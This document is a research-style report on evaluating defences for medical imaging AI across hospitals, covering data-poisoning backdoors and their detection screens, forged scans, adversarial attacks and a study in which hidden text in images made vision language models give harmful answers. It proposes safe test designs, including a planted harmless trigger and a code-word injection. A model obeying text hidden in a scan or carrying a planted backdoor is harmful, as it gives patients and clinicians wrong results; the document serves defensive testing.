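Radiology's professional bodies give priority to other kinds of security. In August 2025, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) issued a joint white paper on protecting imaging data and devices. The paper warns that AI and other information systems can create weak points as well as improve efficiency, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. Hardner (2026) reports in *Mitigating Cyber Risk* that the paper also warns that an outside AI or cloud service could become a single point of failure.

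Keen's *Radiology vs. ransomware* describes practical advice that four of the white paper's authors gave at a meeting in 2026. They recommended controlling access, installing updates promptly, training staff and rehearsing recovery from a network failure. They also said that contracts with vendors should guarantee notice of breaches and access to security logs. None of the recommendations in Keen's article involves testing an AI model with altered images. Medical physicists have similar priorities. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, by Siochi, Balter and colleagues (2025), focuses on keeping radiology and radiotherapy departments running.

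These priorities reflect the attacks that hospitals report. Keen cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025. The white paper's lead author, Po-Hao Chen, told the meeting that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. He also said such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, which is hard to verify without data. No published case appears to describe an adversarial example harming a patient.

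A hospital with few security staff may therefore benefit more from updating old workstations and testing its backups than from hosting an attack test. Someone who can alter scans on the hospital's network could probably also encrypt the archive or swap two patients' images, and better network security helps against all of these. Another simple measure is to have the scanner digitally sign every image, so that the AI system can reject any file that has changed since.

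The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because an altered scan may look normal and staff may take the resulting mistake for an ordinary AI error. Network security can fail, an insider may have legitimate access to scans, and some scans arrive from outside on discs. Benoît Desjardins, who also co-wrote the white paper, advises hospitals to prepare as if an attack were already under way. These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they don't show that such attacks are common.

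The cost may also be lower than it seems, because only the test hospitals need to take part, not every hospital that buys the product. The manufacturer can pay them for their staff's time. In FeTS, setting up the software and solving technical problems was more of a burden than running the models. A group that has already done that work for ordinary external validation could add black-box attacks on X-rays fairly cheaply.

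If attacks are very rare, a defence can do more harm than good, which gives hospitals another reason to want a test. On CAMELYON17, adversarial training was worthwhile at the unseen hospital only if attackers tampered with more than about 3.4% of images, and nothing suggests that real attacks are nearly that common. Before using a defence, a hospital should know how much worse it makes the model perform on untampered images. Measuring this takes only ordinary predictions from the model with and without the defence.

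Cost is a good reason not to require every hospital to run white-box attacks. It is a much weaker reason to skip testing when a manufacturer advertises its product as resistant to attack, or when the product acts on scans that no radiologist checks. In those cases, the manufacturer should pay for an independent test at several hospitals.

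## What changes for defences against poisoned data, forged scans and hidden instructions?

An adversarial example is a scan altered after the developer has finished the model, so a tester can use the same unchanged model at every hospital. Poisoning happens during training, so the tester has to train new models and vary the source of the poisoned images and the look of the trigger, as well as the hospital that supplies the test images. For defences against forged scans and hidden instructions, the main differences between hospitals are what a genuine scan looks like and what text normally appears on it.

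### How screening finds poisoned images

Two common screens examine a network's internal response to each training image, which is a long list of numbers. One of them, activation clustering, splits the images that share a label into two groups, putting images with similar responses together. If the smaller group is small enough, the screen flags every image in it. The size limit is necessary because the method always produces two groups, even when no images are poisoned.

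The other screen, spectral signatures, finds the direction v in which the responses to images with the same label vary most. It then gives each image the score

s = ((a − ā) · v)²

where a is the response to that image and ā is the average response for the label. Poisoned images should get high scores.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both screens on small chest X-rays and on the everyday photographs in CIFAR-10. The planted trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel white square near one corner. The clustering screen flagged the smaller group of images with a given label only if it held at most 35% of the images with that label.

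| Training images | Share poisoned | Triggered test images given the planted label | Poisoned images found by clustering | AUC of the spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.55 |

The 35% limit probably explains why clustering found nothing in the last row. If the attacker poisons a share p of all training images, and the planted label originally belonged to a share q, then the poisoned share of the images with that label is

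p ÷ (q + p)

For CIFAR-10, with p and q both 10%, this is 50%, which is over the limit. For the chest X-rays, it was 28%. Tamang did not confirm this explanation and does not explain why the spectral score failed.

If the explanation is right, the same screen could succeed or fail depending on how common a disease is in the training data. Suppose an attacker poisons 5% of the images and labels them "tuberculosis". If 20% of the images already had that label, a fifth of the tuberculosis images are now poisoned and the screen can flag them. If only 5% had it, half of the tuberculosis images are poisoned and the screen flags none of them.

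### Mistaking a scanner for an attack

Bender and colleagues showed that networks can recognise which machine produced an image, so a screen that looks for an unusual group of images may flag those from one scanner instead of an attack. This is an inference, because Tamang's experiments did not compare scanners. However, clustering flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images in two of five training runs, and none in the other three.

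Suppose 1,000 X-rays have the label "healthy": 880 clean images from machine A, 100 clean images from machine B, and 20 poisoned images from machine A. If clustering separates the images by machine, it flags the 100 clean images from machine B and misses all 20 poisoned ones. A developer who deletes the flagged images then has no healthy examples from machine B, and the model may do worse on that machine's patients.

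The spectral score has the same weakness. A group that is a share r of the images, at a distance D from the rest, adds about r(1 − r)D² to the variation. At equal distances, the 10% of images from machine B add more than four times as much as the 2% that are poisoned. The trigger would dominate the score only if it shifted the network's responses more than about 2.1 times as far as the change of machine does.

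Screening each machine's images separately should help, if somebody recorded which machine produced them. But it also makes the groups smaller, so the same number of poisoned images makes up a larger share. If an attacker adds 60 poisoned images to machine B's 100, those 60 make up 37.5% of the group, which is over the 35% limit.

A trigger can also resemble an ordinary feature of a scan. Radiographers often place a metal letter in the corner of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. If the trigger looks like one hospital's letter, a person checking the training images may not notice it, and that hospital's untouched scans may set off the backdoor by accident. At another hospital, software that crops the edges of images could remove the trigger, making an ineffective defence appear to work.

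*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, describes earlier work in which tools that highlight the pixels behind a prediction helped expose a backdoor in a chest X-ray model. But a highlighted corner doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because a model without one may have learned to use a marker in that corner as a shortcut.

Some defences examine the finished model instead of its training data. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one for models that locate objects in pictures. The defence compares how often the model predicts each kind of object with how often that kind occurs in the training data, and treats a large difference as a sign of a backdoor. If a hospital ran such a check on its own scans, an unusual mix of diseases might cause a false alarm.

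### A safe test with a planted trigger

A tester can plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model. This is a proposed design:

1. Use de-identified images on an isolated computer, as for attacked scans, and never plant anything in the product itself.
2. Train the copy on a harmless task, such as telling frontal chest X-rays from side views. The trigger, a plain geometric shape, makes the copy answer "side".
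3. Have one person plant the trigger and keep the list of altered images, while another runs the defence without seeing the list. Tamang's software enforces the same separation.
4. Place the poisoned images in the largest hospital's data, in the data from a less common scanner, or across all hospitals. Use two triggers, one unfamiliar and one similar to a local marker. With an unpoisoned control, this makes seven versions of the training data.
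5. Train five models on each version, 35 in all, and test them on untouched and triggered scans from unseen hospitals.
6. Delete the models and the altered images afterwards.

An invented label such as "test" would be even safer than "side", but it would spoil the experiment because every image with that label would be poisoned. A screen that compares images within a label would have no clean ones to use for comparison. The harmless task is also a limited test, because diagnosis depends on finer details than identifying the direction of the view does. A defence that passes should be tested again with a diagnostic model on the same isolated computer.

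The tester should report how many poisoned images the defence found, how many clean images it flagged from each machine, and the model's clean accuracy on each machine after the developer removes the flagged images. The tester should also report the backdoor's success rate without the defence. If the trigger works on only 20% of an unseen hospital's scans without the defence, a low success rate with it is little evidence that the defence works.

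### How few poisoned images are enough?

The broadest claim about medical data poisoning comes from a January 2026 review of 41 security studies by Abtahi and colleagues. They concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare AI system, and that attacks typically succeed at least 60% of the time. They also argue that success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the dataset, so a larger dataset does not weaken the attack.

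Their paper is a synthesis, with no new attacks or multi-site experiment. Its eight scenarios, including a poisoned pneumonia detector and a compromised hospital in a shared training project, are hypothetical. The estimate that detection often takes 6 to 12 months comes from expert judgement. In Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi says the paper does not suggest such attacks are happening now.

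The evidence for medical images is weaker than the headline suggests. The figures for X-ray and pathology networks come mostly from general image benchmarks, with "some medical imaging datasets". One of the main references is BadNets, an early backdoor study that used handwritten digits and traffic signs. The claim that the required number of poisoned samples stays constant as the dataset grows rests mainly on a study of large language models.

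Tamang's results show that a small number of poisoned images can be enough. About 47 poisoned X-rays gave an attack success rate of 98.9%, and 500 poisoned photographs gave 91.7%. But both were 1% of their datasets, so the results can't show whether the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset matters. A direct test would plant the same 250 images in medical datasets of 10,000, 100,000 and a million images.

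### Can comparing hospitals reveal the source?

In one of Abtahi and colleagues' examples, 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 images each, and one of them adds 250 poisoned images. These make up 0.025% of the pooled data but about 1.2% of that hospital's contribution, so the poisoned share is about 50 times higher when each hospital's data is examined separately. This advantage disappears if the attacker can add five poisoned images to every hospital's data.

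Federated training can remove it as well. Unlike federated evaluation, this approach involves hospitals in building the model. Each hospital trains a copy on its own scans and sends its changes to a central server, which combines them. The server never receives the scans, and privacy measures may also prevent it from inspecting each hospital's changes. Abtahi and colleagues warn that poisoned changes can then spread to every participant while their origin stays hidden.

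The usual defence is to combine the changes in a way that limits the effect of outliers. Suppose nine hospitals each submit a change of 1 to one model parameter and the tenth submits a change of 3. The average is 1.2, but the median is 1, so using the median removes the tenth hospital's influence. This helps if that hospital is an attacker, but if it is the only one with a particular scanner, the defence discards what the model needed to learn about that machine. Abtahi and colleagues also consider these methods inadequate against an attacker who keeps each change within the normal range.

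If investigators already know the trigger, they can look for its source by retraining the model without data from some of the hospitals. Leaving out half the remaining candidates each time would identify the one hospital among 50 that supplied the poisoned data in about six rounds. This works only if the hospitals kept their original data, and it doesn't help find an unknown trigger.

Abtahi and colleagues propose monitoring disagreement within an ensemble, a group of different models that read the same scans. These could come from several vendors or include older versions of the same product. Staff first measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for sudden changes, especially in one group of patients. If one vendor's model starts to disagree with the others, this may be a sign of poisoning. The proposal has not been validated, and Abtahi and colleagues list false alarms and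 staff workload among the open questions.

A new scanner could cause the same pattern if only one vendor had trained its model on that machine. A backdoor may cause almost no disagreement until the attacker uses it. Suppose the models normally disagree on 4% of 1,000 scans a week, and one scan carries the trigger. That scan would raise the rate to about 4.1%, but chance alone can move it by more than a percentage point. If several vendors built their products on the same poisoned pretrained model, the products could all agree on the wrong answer.

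A test of this defence should therefore include clean data from a new scanner, poisoned data from a familiar scanner, and poisoned data from a new scanner. The defence is useful only if its alarms distinguish these cases.

### Forged scans across scanners and generators

A defender against forged scans has to decide whether an image is genuine. In a study published in *Radiology*, Tordjman and co-workers (2026) tested how well 17 radiologists from 12 hospitals in six countries could do this. The 264 X-rays, half real and half fake, were divided into two sets. The fakes in one set showed several body parts and were made with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Those in the other were chest X-rays made with RoentGen, a specialised image generator.

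ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that only 7 of the 17 radiologists noticed fakes in the GPT-4o set when they did not know the study's purpose. Once they knew, they correctly classified 75% of the images in that set and 70% in the RoentGen set. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that individual scores on the GPT-4o images ranged from 58% to 92% and did not correlate with experience.

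The readers worked at the 12 hospitals, so the study shows that radiologists from many places struggle to detect these fakes, but not how detection varies with the hospital or scanner that produced the genuine images.

AI models' ability to detect fake scans depended heavily on which generator had made the scans. GPT-4o scored 85.1% on its own fakes, the best of four models, but only 75.5% on the RoentGen set, where another of the four reached 89% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The two sets also showed different body parts, so the generator may not explain the whole difference. Such results also date quickly. By July 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) were already testing fakes from two newer generators in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*.

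Purpose-built detectors do better, and Raciti, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) tested one on unfamiliar scanners. In *The K-Space Signature*, they convert each brain MRI into a spectrum that shows the strength of its coarse and fine patterns. They then subtract the average spectrum of the genuine training scans, which removes much of the shared anatomy and leaves traces of the scanner or image generator. A network classifies the remainder. It was over 99% accurate on fakes from several generators and up to 93% accurate when the genuine scans came from three scanner models absent from its training data.

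The 93% is a best case, and even that could be too low for routine use. Suppose the detector misclassifies 7% of genuine scans and 7% of fakes, and 10 of a hospital's 10,000 scans are forged. It would catch about 9 forgeries and raise about 700 false alarms. The fakes in this study were entirely synthetic, whereas an attacker might add a tumour to a genuine scan and leave the scanner's traces intact in the rest of the image.

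In *CTForensics*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied the image generator instead. They trained a detector on CT slices from one generator and tested it on slices from ten, nine of them new to the detector. Average accuracy was 96.0%, and average precision, which measures how well the scores rank fakes above genuine slices, was 99.96%. The detector ranked the slices almost perfectly but still misclassified 4% of them, which suggests that its fixed threshold for calling a slice fake was wrong for some generators.

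All the genuine slices came from one collection, CT-RATE, so the test doesn't show what happens at another hospital. It may also have been too easy. In two of the test sets, the scans with an artificially added or removed tumour came from a different source from the genuine ones, so a detector could score well by recognising the collection. *MedForge* (2026) reports accuracy above 89% on four sets of unfamiliar fakes, but two of those sets contained only fakes, and the researchers added genuine X-rays from another collection, MIMIC-CXR.

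A fairer test would start with genuine scans from each unseen hospital and forge half of them with each generator. The tester would save the other half through the same software without changing their content, so that the detector could not use differences in scanner or file format to identify the forgeries. Results should be reported for each combination of hospital and generator, because a detector might handle a new scanner and a new generator separately but fail when both are new.

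The *Radiology* study's recommendations include digital signatures, according to RSNA. Checking a signature doesn't rely on recognising a fake by its texture, but it would reject genuine files that a hospital system compresses or converts after signing.

### Instructions hidden in medical images

Systems that read images and text together may treat words inside a scan as a request from the user. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann and colleagues, 2025) tested four general-purpose models from 2024 and found that hidden text could make all of them give harmful answers about medical images. Some of the text was not obvious to a human observer. The study compared models and kinds of hidden text but did not compare hospitals, and newer models may respond differently.

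A hospital could remove text from images before the model sees them, search the text for suspicious commands, or design the system so that words in a scan can never count as instructions. The first two defences depend heavily on what text is normal at that hospital:

- Ultrasound pictures often have measurements and settings burned into the pixels, while many CT slices have no text. A filter that removes all text may also delete the letter that shows which side of the body is in the picture.
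- A filter developed on English text may miss a command in Turkish or Arabic, or flag harmless words that it cannot read.
- Report templates often contain phrases such as "compare with previous examination". These are instructions to a doctor, and a filter may mistake them for an attack.

Image size matters as well, because shrinking a scan can make small text unreadable at one hospital but not at another.

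A safe test can use a harmless instruction, such as asking the model to include a meaningless code word in its report. The tester adds the instruction to copies of scans from each hospital, in the languages used there, and counts how often the code word appears with and without the filter. The tester should also run scans with only their normal text as controls, and count how often the filter removes something a radiologist needs and how often the model's diagnosis changes. Even a filter that blocks every code word could cause a surgeon to operate on the wrong side if it sometimes deletes the marker showing left or right.

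## Does passing at several hospitals show that a defence will work at the next?

Passing at five or ten hospitals is stronger evidence for a defence than passing at one. How much stronger depends on how the results vary and how the tester chose the hospitals. It helps to compare the hospitals' results before averaging them, because an average can hide a problem that has a simple fix.

### Reading the pattern

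The table shows three invented sets of results for the six-hospital plan proposed earlier. Each figure is a conditional robust accuracy, the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack.

| Pattern | A (source), vendor 1, mostly outpatients | D, vendor 1, older inpatients | E, vendor 3, outpatients | F, vendor 1, mixed patients | F, vendor 3, mixed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar loss everywhere | 78% | 66% | 65% | 67% | 66% |
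| Loss with one vendor | 78% | 76% | 53% | 77% | 55% |
| Loss in one patient group | 78% | 60% | 77% | 72% | 73% |

If the drop is similar at every other hospital, the 78% measured at A is probably too high. The developer may have tuned the defence on the same images that produced that figure. The tester can check this by attacking images taken at A after the developer finished work. If the result is about 66% there too, the company should withdraw the 78% claim. If it is still 78%, the model has adapted to something particular to A and needs retraining on images from more hospitals.

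A loss of protection on one vendor's machines suggests that their image processing is the cause. To check, the tester can adjust the contrast and noise of vendor 3's images to match vendor 1's and repeat the attack. If protection returns, the image processing caused the loss.

The tester should also compare similar patients, because the effects of equipment are often hard to separate from differences between patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures by age, sex, pain and similar factors, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched them by scanner model, manufacturer and the urgency of the X-ray, it fell to 0.52, little better than guessing.

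The remedy for a vendor problem is to retrain with that vendor's images or to restrict the product to the machines it passed on. Restriction has a precedent in IDx-DR, a commercial system that looks for diabetic eye disease and requires a specific camera (Price, 2022, *Distributed Governance of Medical AI*).

In the last row of the table, the defence may work equally well at every hospital for similar patients. Suppose it preserves 55% of correct answers for older inpatients and 80% for other patients. If older inpatients make up 8% of the correctly classified patients at A and 80% at D, the defence preserves 78% of correct answers overall at A and 60% at D. Comparing its scores for older inpatients at A and D would test this explanation. If the scores match, the developer should retrain on more older inpatients. Until then, a radiologist should check every result for this group.

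Differences in patient mix can explain only part of a drop in performance. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 on outside data. Adjusting for differences in patients raised it to 0.68, recovering about a third of the fall.

The best defence at the source hospital is sometimes not the best elsewhere. When the ranking changes, the tester should first rule out chance by comparing the defences on the same images and repeating the training. Alhamoud and colleagues found no change in ranking between their two forms of adversarial training. TRADES had higher average accuracy under AutoAttack than PGD training on source and unseen images in all five collections, although some of its leads were small.

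However, rankings can change quickly, at least for ordinary accuracy. In the experiments by Li and colleagues with noisy handwritten digits, the best small networks trained with a method called CAD scored 94% at noise level 4, compared with 93% for Mixup. At level 5, CAD scored 79% and Mixup 84%. If noise seems to have caused a change in ranking, the tester can add it to the source images in small steps and see whether the ranking changes there too.

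The remedy is to withdraw any claim that one defence is best everywhere and to prefer the defence with the highest score at its worst hospital. Because results from these hospitals guided that choice, the tester needs to confirm it at new hospitals.

If a detector raises too many false alarms at a new hospital but doesn't miss more attacks, the cause is probably the upward shift in scores described earlier. Resetting the threshold is enough if the detection rate then matches the source hospital's. Van Calster and colleagues report something similar for ordinary prediction models. A model's ability to rank patients by risk usually declines less at a new site than the accuracy of its risk estimates.

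With only a few hospitals, any of these patterns could arise by chance. An explanation the tester thought of after seeing the results needs checking on new images. If the tester can't find a cause, the company should withdraw the claim, because nobody can predict where the defence will fail next.

### When every hospital passes

Suppose a share q of all hospitals would fail the test. If the tester picks k hospitals at random, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − q)^k. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

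q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Hospitals tested, all passing | Upper bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The bound is a worst case for the share of hospitals where the defence would fail, not an estimate of that share. Passing at all five hospitals tested is consistent with a defence that works everywhere, but also with one that fails at nearly half of all hospitals. If the defence passes at all ten hospitals tested, the bound is 26%, and if it fails at one of the ten, the bound rises to 39%.

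The calculation also assumes that the test never passes a hospital by mistake. If it wrongly passes a share b of the hospitals that should fail, the bound becomes q ÷ (1 − b). In the six-hospital plan, the whole 95% interval for the loss has to be below 10 points, so b is at most about 2.5% and barely changes the bound. A more lenient test might pass any hospital with a measured loss below 10 points. A hospital with a true loss just over 10 points would then pass almost half the time, and the bound for ten hospitals could be as high as 52%.

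### Predicting the next hospital's score

Counting passes and failures ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose a defence has conditional robust accuracies of 78%, 72%, 66%, 60% and 54% at five unseen hospitals. The mean is 66% and the standard deviation s is about 9.5 points. Two intervals follow from these figures:

- Confidence interval for the mean = 66 ± t × s ÷ √k
- Prediction interval for one new hospital = 66 ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

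With five hospitals, the multiplier t for 95% intervals is 2.78. The confidence interval runs from about 54% to 78%, and the prediction interval from about 37% to 95%.

The confidence interval is for the average across all hospitals like these five. A hospital deciding whether to buy the product needs the prediction interval, which also includes the variation between hospitals. On the same assumptions, the next hospital has about a 30% chance of scoring below 60%.

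Testing more hospitals narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 20 hospitals and the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would be 62% to 70%, but the prediction interval would still be 46% to 86%. Even with thousands of hospitals, the prediction interval would extend almost 19 points either side of the mean, because the hospitals themselves differ.

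Some of the spread comes from the limited number of images at each hospital. With 370 correctly classified images per hospital, removing this effect would lower the standard deviation only from 9.5 to about 9.2 points, so more images per hospital would barely narrow the prediction interval.

Published medical results can vary just as widely. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients will die in hospital. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The model used clinical data rather than images, and the tests did not include attacks.

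### Why volunteer hospitals are not a random sample

Both calculations assume that the tester picked the hospitals at random from a defined population and that their results are independent. The prediction interval also assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, and five hospitals are too few to check this.

The tester often can't say what the population is. According to *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, clinical researchers usually relate a model's failure on new data to an assumed wider population, while machine learning researchers tend to compare the datasets they have. The bound on failures applies to a wider population, so "at most 45% of hospitals" means little unless the tester says whether this covers teaching hospitals in one country or every hospital that might buy the product.

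Hospitals that volunteer are often teaching hospitals, because they have research staff and computers to spare. Developers also tend to get their training data from teaching hospitals. Price points out in *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* that developers typically train medical AI at leading hospitals, with experienced staff and good data, although much of its promise lies in places with fewer resources. Volunteers may therefore resemble the hospitals that supplied the training data more than the typical customer does, which would make the defence look better than it is.

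A model's performance can depend on the type of hospital. An ovarian cancer study described by Van Calster and colleagues covered 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Every model did better at the specialist centres, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

Shared equipment makes hospitals' results less independent. Suppose ten hospitals pass, but they use only two makes of machine between them, and whether the defence works depends only on the make. The test has then sampled two makes rather than ten hospitals, and the upper bound on the share of makes that would fail is 78% instead of 26%.

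A tester can reduce these problems by drawing hospitals at random from a national list, with separate draws for teaching, community and rural hospitals, and paying them to take part. The tester should also report how many refused. But Van Calster and colleagues say that even good, consistent results from tens of varied locations can't guarantee that a model will work at a new one.

### Should local validation replace external validation?

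Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that passing tests on a few outside datasets is the wrong standard. Researchers often choose those datasets because they are available, not because they represent the hospitals that will use the model. Patients and practices change over time, and hospitals act on the same output in different ways.

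They propose that every hospital test a model before using it and regularly afterwards. The hospital first runs the model on its own past data. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording the results and comparing them with the true diagnoses without using them in patient care. Staff can then fine-tune the model on the data collected.

*The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary system that predicts a hospital-acquired infection well at hospital A but poorly at hospital B, because only A has a programme to control antibiotic use. The failure at B is no reason for A to stop using a system that helps its own patients. By the same logic, a hospital where a defence works can keep using it even if it fails elsewhere.

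The case against external validation is strongest for models that depend on how a hospital works, such as the infection system. Nigam Shah, a co-author of the paper by Youssef and colleagues, says in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) that models based on biology alone should work the same way for everyone. Futoma and colleagues also accept that some imaging models might work across many regions, but warn that CT models are sensitive to the machine used.

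Defences for imaging models are somewhere in between. Lung anatomy is much the same at every hospital, but a defence can depend on fine image texture that comes from the scanner. That is a good reason to test locally, but multi-site tests are still needed. Futoma and colleagues themselves say that data from several centres in the target population are the only way to check whether a model generalises to a new institution.

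Fine-tuning is a particular problem for a defended model because ordinary fine-tuning rewards correct answers on clean scans and does nothing to preserve resistance to attack. A hospital could therefore improve clean accuracy while weakening the defence. The fine-tuned model would also differ from the one in the multi-site test. Youssef and colleagues don't discuss attacks in their proposal.

The main objection to relying on local tests is that many hospitals can't run them. Price, writing before Youssef and colleagues, calls it "a recipe for failure" to expect every site to build its own oversight system. He supports local oversight but thinks hospitals need outside help with it. His examples come from well-resourced institutions. Duke tests each model on past data, then on current data, then in the background with a small group of users, and finally in a prospective study. The University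 of Michigan runs models in the background for at least six months.

Surveys and interviews support his concern. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes a study of US hospitals, which found that local evaluation was more common at those with high operating margins, those in multi-hospital systems and those that had developed their own models. In England, people interviewed for Health Education England's *Local validation* doubted whether each health setting could sustain the resources it requires.

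All these sources concern ordinary evaluation. Attack tests also need special expertise, and white-box tests need the model's parameters, which manufacturers are unlikely to give to every customer. *Establishing a validation infrastructure for imaging-based artificial intelligence algorithms before clinical implementation* (2024) says that intellectual property and patient privacy already hinder ordinary testing of imaging AI. It is therefore unrealistic to expect a small hospital to design and run a full attack test alone.

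### Test before release, check at installation, retest after changes

It could be more sensible to split the testing between an independent tester and the hospitals. The tester would run the full multi-site test before release and publish the prediction interval, the lowest score and a list of the machines covered. Each hospital would then run a short check prepared by the tester. Nobody appears to have tried this for defences, so these details are a proposal.

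If the product includes a detector, the local check can start by running it on clean scans in silent mode. A detector set to flag 5% of clean scans should raise about 10 alarms on 200 of them. Fewer than 4 or more than 16 alarms would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. In the earlier threshold example, a shift of one standard deviation produced 52 alarms in one direction and about 1 in the other, so this check would reveal either shift.

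Protection can fall sharply while accuracy on clean scans hardly changes, as happened on CAMELYON17. The hospital should therefore also attack about 100 X-rays that the model classifies correctly, using a sealed copy of the model and attack software. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 attack steps from each of five starting points would take about four minutes on one graphics processor. Installing the software securely and confirming the diagnoses would take much longer.

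A small check can find only large failures. For example, if the multi-site results suggest that 66% of correct answers should remain correct, a hospital might reject the defence if fewer than 55 out of 100 do.

| True conditional robust accuracy at the hospital | Chance that the defence fails the check |
|---|---|
| 66% | About 1% |
| 56% | About 38% |
| 50% | About 82% |
| 40% | Almost 100% |

The check would therefore catch a collapse but miss most 10-point losses. The multi-site test measures moderate losses better because it uses many more images. About 1% of sound installations would fail the check by chance, so a hospital should test a second sample after a failure before switching anything off.

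The local attack test is much less practical for 3D scans, because testing 100 patients would take weeks by the earlier estimate. A hospital could run the clean check itself and send de-identified scans to a secure enclave for the attacks, if its privacy rules allow this.

A defence that passes at installation may still fail later. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on data from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. At the start of the study period in 2001, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011, it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%. Its ability to rank patients by risk showed no steady decline. A detector's threshold could go out of date in the same way, even while the detector still separates attacked scans from clean ones.

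Van Calster and colleagues note that a prediction model may perform worse when measurements are more careful than those used to develop it. A new scanner with sharper, less noisy images could therefore weaken a defence, although no published study appears to have measured protection before and after an upgrade.

What to repeat, and who should do it, depends on the change:

| Change | What to repeat | Who should do it |
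|---|---|---|
| New scanner, scanner software or file conversion | Local clean and attack checks | The hospital, with support from the manufacturer |
| New version of the model or defence | Multi-site test, then local checks | Independent tester, then hospitals |
| Local fine-tuning or a new threshold | Local checks, with the attack adapted to the new settings | The hospital, with software from the tester |
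| A stronger published attack | Attack tests on the original multi-site data | Independent tester |
| No known change | Clean check at regular intervals | The hospital |

A stronger attack affects every customer, so rerunning the test centrally is more efficient than having each hospital do it. Scanner updates can also be partly checked centrally. If 200 hospitals are due to receive the same update, a few could install it first, run the attack check and warn the others if protection falls. Hospitals with unusual settings or patients would still need their own check.

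Retesting depends on somebody noticing the change. DICOM files can record the machine's model and software version, so the AI system could alert staff when either changes. Changes to the archive or to file conversion may leave no such record, so the hospital should repeat the clean check even when nothing seems to have changed.
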